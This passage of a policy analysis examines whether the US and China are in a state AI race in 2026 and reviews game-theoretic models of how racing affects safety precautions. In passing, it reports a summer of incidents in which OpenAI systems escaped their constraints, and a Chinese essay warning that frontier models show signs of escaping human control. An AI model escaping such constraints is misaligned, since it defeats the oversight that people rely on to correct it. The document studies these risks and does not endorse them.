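Talk of public ownership is harder to interpret. In June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, senior officials had reportedly discussed taking equity stakes in the major AI companies, and Sam Altman had reportedly suggested to Trump that OpenAI might give the government shares voluntarily. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take 50% of the big AI companies' stock as a tax and put it in a public wealth fund. The idea appealed to all three for different reasons. The administration wants to beat China, OpenAI wants to stay on good terms with the administration, and Sanders wants the public to own part of the industry. A 50% stake might take control away from the companies' managers,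 which a small stake would not do, but the reports of the administration's talks mention no figure and no veto over training or release.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as covering exactly what the law already calls artificial intelligence, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The order does not launch a superintelligence programme or give instructions to any lab. The newspaper explains the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, at a time when 71% of Americans in one poll preferred stricter guardrails and 73% would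 oppose a new data centre in their community.

The order also removes officials' use of the word "superintelligence" as a possible indicator. An official who wrote about superintelligence before the order probably meant AI far beyond human ability, but one who does so now may mean the question-answering service on America.gov, a federal information site. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported that the White House described the site in the new vocabulary the week of the order.

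The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has more to do with China. It is a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Trump told it to ensure that the United States continues "to lead the world" in AI. Clayton stated the motive for racing more directly than officials usually do. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks carried by Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that the leading country can better handle the dangers, particularly those from adversaries.

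The force's powers are less clear. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, which is a branch of the military, but nothing made public gives Clayton authority over a lab. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. Trump might have chosen an intelligence chief to run a secret project, or because he wanted one trusted official to coordinate the agencies after a summer of incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints. The force's report is due after 120 days, about 1 February 2027. A request in it for classified computing sites, or for powers over training, would be much stronger evidence of a secret project than Clayton's appointment is.

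The administration has loosened some chip controls and tightened others. It allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that exports of advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms outside China also need licences. Chinese labs had also been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centres entirely.

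Commerce published the rule, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, which suggests the decision came from the centre of government. The rule also came during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying and chip smuggling, over which Nvidia's chief executive lost his job, so embarrassment may explain the timing better than strategy does.

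The United States had supported its own labs and denied chips to China, but it had not directed the labs' work. It had restricted chip exports since October 2022, and from July 2025 it was openly trying to remove obstacles for American labs. The June 2026 order on early government access to new models is voluntary, and Trump called the commitment that AI executives signed at the White House "morally binding". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had not given the Pentagon control of the company's training or releases. The National Security Agency reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos for offensive hacking, possibly with help from the company's staff, which makes the government an important customer. The November rule comes closest to state direction because it limits whom data centres may serve, but it governs access to chips and leaves American labs free to decide what to train and when to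 release it.

### China

Chinese leaders were slower to name their opponent, and the 2017 plan named no rival. Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He said AI should always remain under human control and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. That phrase criticizes American chip controls without naming the United States.

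The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was more direct. In a September article in state media, he described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint (2026). A reader who requires a senior leader to name the rival could therefore date China's declaration to that month, nine years after the plan.

Chen also listed dangers, including threats to Communist Party rule and critical infrastructure. Chinese officials have written for some time about AI escaping human control. The internet regulator warned in the 2025 edition of its safety framework that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In November 2026 an essay from Qiushi, the party's theory journal, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence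 explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The essay is better evidence that Chinese negotiators would take a proposal on loss of control seriously than that Beijing would accept one. It does not show that Beijing was ready to slow down. In September a foreign ministry spokesman had dismissed American calls to slow AI innovation as "fearmongering" meant to hobble a rival. That statement is compatible with the essay, because a government can believe that AI might escape control and also suspect that the leading country is using the danger as an excuse to keep its lead.

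China has plenty of state support for AI, but little of it goes directly to frontier models. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described this support to a House committee in April 2026. His *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) cites a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, for which robots and other "embodied AI" are a key target. The whole fund is about a fifth of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

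China treats chips as its most urgent priority. Chan describes the drive for a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like", and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese makers had nearly 41%, about half of it Huawei's. But American-led controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so its factories must print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype of such a machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

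There is little evidence that China has tried to deny American labs what they need to develop AI. It doesn't make a chip that they need, and its companies let anyone, including Americans, download many of their best models. Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025, but it did so in response to tariffs, and the restrictions affected American industry in general. There is better evidence that China has tried to keep its AI expertise from rivals. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and by June 2026 China had extended its trade-secret protections to data and algorithms. These measures keep a rival from learning what Chinese labs know, but they do little to slow American labs.

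The Chinese government reviews models before companies release them to the public, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, and it requires chatbots to echo the Communist Party's positions. The review gives the government a binding say over releases, so China crossed the third threshold years before the U.S. government had any comparable power. Much of the review's purpose is censorship, so it is weak evidence of a race.

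Mint reports that Chinese officials reacted to Mythos with alarm and pushed domestic companies to match its ability to find security flaws. In August a Chinese lab, Z.AI, announced that it had done so. Its co-founder Tang Jie had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, in an effort called the "Touch High Project", and would put billions of dollars into safety. Unlike the 2017 plan and the robot fund, the government's pressure was a reaction to a particular American model. As far as Mint's report shows, the self-improvement project was Z.AI's own decision.

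### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two countries had also begun to negotiate, even as each declared the other its rival. Negotiators held talks on AI in the days before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. The visit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026", and an agreement to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

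An incident channel could be useful even to countries racing each other. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials would need to find out quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. But the channel does not limit what either side builds, and Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that a country in the lead does not open its technology up to the other side.

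Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, hoped for more in November. In a speech on the 10th, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he had not said whether the incident channel was working.

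Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Earlier that day, Trump had told the summit of Pacific economies that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks. According to China's published account of the meeting, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the account.

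Bessent announced the one new result in a CNBC interview after returning to Washington. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement appears in no written statement. Without a text, nobody can say which actions count as major or what a human has to do to be involved, so an officer who spends ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets might satisfy the agreement.

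As far as the public record shows, the dialogue planned for November shrank to a conversation between the two presidents. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe no exchange of testing methods and no working channel, though officials may have arranged both privately. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The talks are evidence that both governments want to avoid an accident, but they don't show much restraint, because neither government has agreed to build more slowly or to build less.

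### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead run from two months to two years. The spread is partly a matter of what people are measuring.

Trump gave the largest estimate of America's lead in September, when he said the country was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two. At the low end, a contributor to The Cipher Brief wrote in April that a lead of more than a year had shrunk to two or three months. Neither cited a test. Neo Research, an AI safety group based in Asia, did test a Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and Transformer reported the result in June.

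| Who | When | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to The Cipher Brief | April 2026 | 2 to 3 months | None given |
| Chan | April 2026 | Several months or more | Industry tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks |
| Neo Research | June 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Its own evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, including hacking |
| Chinese lab researchers, in Mint | September 2026 | Months or more | Their own impressions |
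| Trump | September 2026 | 1 to 2 years | None given |

Everyone cited in the table also had some reason to favour the number they gave. A president has an interest in saying that their country is ahead. The Cipher Brief's contributor was arguing that export controls work badly, which a small gap would support. Neo Research had the least obvious stake and the clearest method, so its estimate of three to six months is the best starting point for released models.

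The real lead is probably somewhat longer. A gap in months usually means the time since an American model first performed as well as the Chinese one does now, and outsiders can only count from when a company shows its model to someone. According to one commentator quoted by Transformer, Anthropic was using Mythos internally about a month before the American government knew of it. Z.AI's announcement in August came four months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, so the gap on that one ability was about five months, counted from internal use. For Trump's figure to be right, American labs would have to be holding back models far better than any they had shown, which he may know of but didn't mention.

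American labs accuse several Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, since Chinese researchers have also published advances of their own. To the extent that China does rely on distillation, a Chinese lab could stay four months behind for years and still be unable to take the lead, because it would then have no better model to copy.

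Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" on chips. Chinese models could still be only a few months behind if Chinese labs can rent foreign chips, buy H200s, smuggle better ones, or get more out of the chips they have. If the November rule stops them from renting foreign chips, their models should begin to fall further behind. Estimates of the model gap for the second half of 2027 will be a fair test of whether that has happened.

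### Whether China is running a different race

In Chan's view, Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology that should make factories, hospitals and government offices work better. He told Congress that AGI is not their goal. He sees China competing instead to get good results from fewer chips, to win adoption for its models, which Chinese labs give away, and to put AI into cars, drones and robots, where its manufacturers are strong. The push for self-sufficiency in chips underlies all three efforts.

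There is a good deal of evidence for the first two. Chinese labs rely heavily on designs that use only part of the model for each piece of text, which saves computing power. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Cipher Brief reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models that other developers have built on them. It is less clear whether China is ahead in putting AI to use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing adoption in the two countries give conflicting results, depending on who was asked and what was counted.

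Chan says China runs these races partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because it is short of chips and capital. The two causes lead to different forecasts. If Chinese leaders prefer useful robots to superintelligence, they will still prefer them when Huawei can supply enough chips. If the shortage is holding them back, the drive for self-sufficiency is preparation for a race they can't yet enter, and a forecaster should expect China to change course around the time that drive succeeds.

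Chinese orders for the H200 are a rough test of how urgently Beijing wants the best model. A government desperate to have it next year would buy every good chip it could get, but Bessent says Chinese orders have been few because China is trying to build its own supply. This supports Chan's view. Beijing is giving up computing power that its labs could use now in exchange for independence later, which would make little sense if it thought the first country to AGI would win everything in 2027. But Chinese labs had less need to buy H200s while they could rent better chips abroad, and Transformer reported that at least seven Chinese universities with military ties were seeking H200s through brokers and rentals. Orders in 2027, with renting restricted, will be better evidence.

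Chan testified in the same month that Anthropic unveiled Mythos, and China's response to the model counts against his view because it looks like pursuit of the American frontier, at least in hacking. The motive may be defensive, since a country wants to find the holes in its software before a rival does. Even so, China would have to match the best American model within months, and do so again when the next alarming ability appears.

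Chan's view therefore accurately describes where the Chinese state puts its money. It is a less reliable forecast of what Beijing would do after a shock. Chan never denied that the two states are competing.

### Has the race begun?

The best argument that a race has begun is that the two governments are responding to each other. In a race, one side's advance makes the other move faster, and this happened in 2026 when an American company unveiled a model and the Chinese government pressed its own companies to match it. Washington, for its part, extended its chip controls from exports to rented computing, and its new AI chief said the country must be first. Both governments rejected calls to slow down, each pointing to the other. The United States also meets much of the narrow definition of a race that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum proposed in 2025, since it prioritizes avoiding delays for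 its own labs and slowing its competitor. They saw no race at the time, but they wrote before Clayton's task force, Chen's article and the reaction to Mythos.

One argument against this is that neither state has given up much. Washington licenses H200s for sale to China, and China buys few of them, whereas a state racing for a decisive weapon would neither sell its rival useful parts nor decline to buy them. Chinese labs release their models to the world. Private investors pay for nearly all the frontier training in America, and DeepSeek was reportedly seeking $7.4 billion in its first funding round in June. Much of the American government's activity in the autumn of 2026 consisted of a new name, a task force and speeches. Voters were turning against AI at the time, and an appeal to beat China was a convenient response. On this reading, companies are racing, while the two governments encourage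 them and practise some ordinary protectionism.

The second argument is strong against the claim that the two states are in an all-out race to AGI. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that each is acting to get more capable AI before the other, because a government can race without betting everything on it. The H200 sales show that there are limits to what Washington will sacrifice for its lead, but the November rule shows that it will give up business for American chip makers and a little goodwill on the day of a summit.

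If a nation-state race means governments acting to reach more capable AI before a rival, the United States has been in one since July 2025 at the latest. The date for China is less certain. Its chip programme is older, but China would have reason to want independence from a hostile supplier even without a race. China's first reported action aimed at catching a particular American frontier model was to pressure its companies after April 2026, so a race between the two states probably began then. That judgement depends heavily on one newspaper's account of what Beijing told the companies. If the account was exaggerated and officials only asked for better defences, the remaining evidence that China is racing would be mostly speeches.

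## What formal models say a race does to caution

A race between states matters for safety only if it changes how carefully people build AI. Formal models are one way to work out whether it would. The modeller specifies who is competing, what each competitor wants and what each gives up by being careful, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. Readers can use the model to see which conclusions follow from which assumptions, and then ask whether the assumptions are true. The model can't predict how careful real labs and governments will be.

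### Enmity and the number of racers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

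A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much capability decides the race, and the larger it is, the less a team can gain by cutting corners on safety.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation in AI, because a lab can know exactly what resources it has without knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. One team then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε:

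- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- The cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams take every precaution, so s = 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

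The table shows the results of applying Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to three invented cases, with μ set to 1. In the first, five labs compete mildly (e = 0.2). In the second, the five labs are bitter competitors (e = 0.8). In the third, two governments each merge their country's labs into one project and are as hostile to each other as the labs in the second case (e = 0.8).

| Competitors | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
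|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs, e = 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| Five labs, e = 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Two national projects, e = 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |

When no racer knows any racer's capability, including its own, the risk depends only on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of racers (n). Going from five racers to two therefore lowers the risk unless enmity rises to more than two and a half times its earlier level. If five mildly competitive labs become two hostile national projects and enmity quadruples, the risk goes from zero to 37.5%. If the labs were already bitter rivals, merging them into two projects halves the risk. If the labs' enmity was above 0.4, the merger lowers the risk however hostile the two governments are, because e cannot exceed 1 in this model.

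The effect on caution depends on how far governments go. If both countries have a state project, there are only two racers. Under support and denial, the labs stay separate, so a government that stirs up hostility raises enmity (e) without lowering the number of teams (n). That moves the race from the safest row of the table to the most dangerous one. The real change would probably be smaller, because the model gives every team the same enmity towards all the others. American labs might instead become more hostile to Chinese labs but friendlier to each other.

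### Knowing who is ahead

In every row of the table, disaster is more likely when the teams know more about capabilities. Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety level Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is s, overtaking is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader sets its safety any higher, the runner-up does better by overtaking. With e = 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.8 can take every precaution, but one ahead by 0.2 runs a 75% risk of disaster. Averaging over all possible gaps gives the 59% risk for two national projects.

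A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and it sometimes wins because its rivals happen to be weak too.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) showed that much of this depends on assuming that the smallest lead decides the race. They added luck, so that a team slightly behind can still win. In their model, publishing everyone's capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when small leads decide the race, as Armstrong and colleagues found for their most hostile teams, but it is often safer when luck plays a larger part.

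They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can cause one too, the risk goes up, because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and because each team is tempted to rely on the other's caution. Assuming that either side can cause a disaster seems better for states, since a country that comes second is unlikely to switch its own system off.

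Emery and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as their historical example. Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery and colleagues think the government pressed ahead partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose. Better information about a rival reduces risk only if the people who receive it become more cautious.

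In the formula s = Δ/e, the leader's level of safety (s) equals its lead (Δ) divided by the enmity between the rivals (e). The formula would predict less caution if both governments became certain that the shortest estimates of the American lead over China were right, and more if they came to believe the longest ones. It also partly supports chip controls, because a wider lead leaves the leader more room for safety. But controls also make the rival more hostile, and if they double both the lead and the enmity, the leader's level of safety stays the same.

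### A race that lasts for months

In these models, each team makes a single choice and the race ends. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead asks how fast three labs would move through a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. The danger grows with capability and with the speed of progress, and shrinks as safety researchers learn more.

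The labs go too fast for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would destroy what all three have at stake, but each lab weighs only its own loss. Second, arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from this, since one of the three will win it anyway.

Gan expresses both reasons as a hurdle. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule delayed all three labs equally, the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25%, because no lab's position in the race would change.

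In the model, racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

Only the common-rule figures are results of the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chose κ to produce that share. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

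| Case | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, three labs | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| Two labs | 11% | 53% | 6% |
| Four labs | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| Prize is a quarter of industry value | 8% | 49% | 6% |
| Risk at full speed assumed to be 25% | 50% | 25% | 4% |

None of these changes reverses the result, but its size does depend on them. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes labs choose a 50% share. In that case, with κ at its original value, they race at the maximum of 95%.

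Gan's model also makes two less visible assumptions that matter as much. The first is that safety research progresses steadily during a delay, which is the only reason delay is useful. Gan calculates that without that progress, labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule. The second is that each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever happens. Over 69 months it would grow roughly 3,000-fold, and the labs would devote just 0.06% of it to research. Investors might not pay for so many chips if AI models stopped improving. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year looks more achievable, but it would reduce the risk only to 47%.

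Partial measures leave the risk high in this model. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% but doesn't limit speed, the labs put all the rest into research. The risk then falls to 54%, compared with 4% if the labs also coordinated their speed. Gan applies this result to the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

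Gan models labs, but the hurdle formula also gives a rough idea of what would happen with states. If two governments race for a prize worth nearly everything (N is 2 and π is close to 1), and r and κ stay the same, the hurdle is 0.5% plus 7.5%, or 8%, almost the same as for three labs. As with enmity in the older model, the larger prize cancels out the benefit of having fewer racers.

### Governments that could hold back

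*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models governments deciding whether to race. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

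A country that accelerates while the other holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c to the danger. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, for example, the gain is 2. The table shows one country's expected payoff when c is less than 2 and when it is more than 2.

| Rival's pace | This country's pace | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 7 | 5 |
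| Accelerated | Baseline | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. If c is 3, a country whose rival holds back does best to hold back too, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, no matter how large c is.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this second kind of game a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence is one. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that states are rational and put survival first. A government that cared more about beating its rival, or that thought the danger was exaggerated, would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

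*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how bad a government must think a catastrophe would be before it will pause rather than race. In the model, each of two states can pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it races and wins. When the states are equally matched, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that each state will pause if the other does, as long as it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To pause while the other races, it must think a catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad as winning is good. If the loser would keep 30% of the prize, these thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9.

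When one state has a large lead, the state behind is the one that needs persuading to pause. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause whatever its rival does. The rival will still prefer to race unless it thinks a catastrophe is about four times as bad as winning is good. If China is behind, American caution would not be enough, and Chinese leaders' fear of losing control would matter more. Qiushi's November 2026 warning about AI is mildly encouraging on this point.

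Roussel and colleagues based the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If it were 5%, the figure of 1.6 would rise to 2.9. Their version of a pause is also unusually attractive, because a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. Under a real ban nobody could win, so a government that wanted to win would be harder to persuade.

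### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. Two states are close to deploying AGI. It will be safe with probability π (unrelated to Gan's π) and otherwise cause damage D to both. Deploying costs I, and a safe AGI is worth V, of which the state that comes second gets a share S. The payoffs are:

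- For deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- For coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. In an invented example, S is 0, π is 80%, I is 8, D is 100 and V is 30. A state that deploys first can expect −4, and one that comes second can expect −20, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens for any V between 10 and 35, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If D were 1,000, the region would extend from 10 to 260.

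Tan's result depends on comparing deployment with letting the rival deploy. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −4, but Tan assumes that the rival is already moving toward deployment. RAND's table has the same result in its last two rows, where the rival has accelerated and this country incurs c either way. So the two models don't contradict each other. Abraham and colleagues describe governments that haven't yet committed themselves, while Tan describes those that think it is too late.

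Tan adds that if a state believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the danger becomes a reason to hurry. For example, a state might put its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. With the other numbers unchanged, it would deploy even an AGI of no value, because it expects −28 from deploying and −30 from waiting for its rival. Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, made a similar argument when he said the leading country could better handle the dangers. If both governments believe their own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

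Sharing the prize would shrink the suicide region. In the example, if the state that came second kept 40% of the prize, the region would cover only values between 50 and about 58. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage. That might work on companies, but it is hard to see who could make a superpower pay.

### Watching and responding

Real governments can change course when they see what a rival is doing, so Abraham and colleagues added a version of the model in which countries choose a pace each round until AGI arrives. Before then, each country benefits from ordinary progress in AI. Restraint is easier to sustain if these benefits are large at a steady pace.

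Whether AGI being close makes countries more or less cautious depends on how dangerous it is. In the example with c = 1, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A country that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back if the steady pace earns at least 0.11 more per round than breaking away would. If the chance is 50%, the steady pace has to earn at least 1 more. With c = 3, a higher chance of AGI makes the country more willing to hold back, because breaking away would mostly hasten a danger that outweighs the prize. So forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should make governments more cautious if they fear AI enough, and less cautious if they don't.

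*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors who can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leader's capability gets ahead of it, both competitors risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race or "pace", which means keeping capability level with safety knowledge. In one numerical example, safety advances at half the speed of a full race. When the risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below 0.5, permanent pacing is not stable. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what each competitor expects of the other. Above 1, pacing is stable and an endless race is not.

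Greater danger therefore restrains competitors in this model, though not in Tan's. A leader that slows down here makes everyone safer right away and can speed up again if its rival takes advantage, whereas in Tan's model waiting only lets someone else win. But if safety is far enough behind at the start, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise produce pacing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider a race in which rivals see a lab's finished AI model only after a delay. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short, because a long one lets a lab that cheats build a lead before anyone reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest in a race where teams decide only once, because information about a rival's strength can push them to take more risks. When rivals decide repeatedly, the same information can help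 sustain an agreement. American and Chinese officials can revise their decisions, so their situation is closer to a race with repeated decisions. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think their results might also apply to the two countries.

Repeated decisions don't always help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, models the United States and China as players who would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play made the competition worse, as did adding AI "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. The two might cooperate only when risks to everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, accumulated.

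### Who decides, where the race ends and what safety costs

All the models of states treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide development and can always speed it up by moving resources away from reducing risk. That is a fair description of a state project, but in December 2026 companies in both countries still largely ran their own training.

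Governments also disagree within themselves, so it is hard to say how bad one thinks a catastrophe would be or how much enmity it has. In 2026, for example, Washington loosened some chip controls and tightened others. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party trying to win the next American election may act against the country's long-term interest. Until governments take control, a better model would have two levels, with labs choosing their precautions and governments changing the prizes and penalties the labs face. Gan's model covers the labs, and the RAND models cover the governments.

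In most of the models, the race also ends when someone builds the decisive system and collects the prize. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommends that the United States prepare for a long race to spread AI through its economy instead of a sprint to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes five overlapping races, including races to adopt AI in the economy and the armed forces, and expects the benefits of advanced AI to build up over years. A country that reached AGI second could then overtake the first if it had fewer damaging accidents.

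If they are right, the winner's advantage is smaller than the bleaker models assume, and those models then imply more caution. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, if the second country's payoff were 7 instead of 2, a country would gain only 0.75 by accelerating, down from 2. That is less than it would lose from the danger even when c is 1, so mutual restraint would become stable. This helps only if governments believe the advantage is smaller.

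The assumption that more safety always means less speed is the most doubtful of the three. Armstrong and colleagues build it in by subtracting every point of safety from a team's score, and Gan does so by making safety and research compete for the same chips. Abraham and colleagues concede that speeding up could backfire if small accidents led to a public backlash that stalled development. Jackson goes further and treats the ability to manage AI risk as a competitive advantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives an economic reason for this. As AI systems take on longer tasks, people's capacity to check the work becomes the scarce resource, so a company that can show its AI did what the customer wanted has something valuable to sell.

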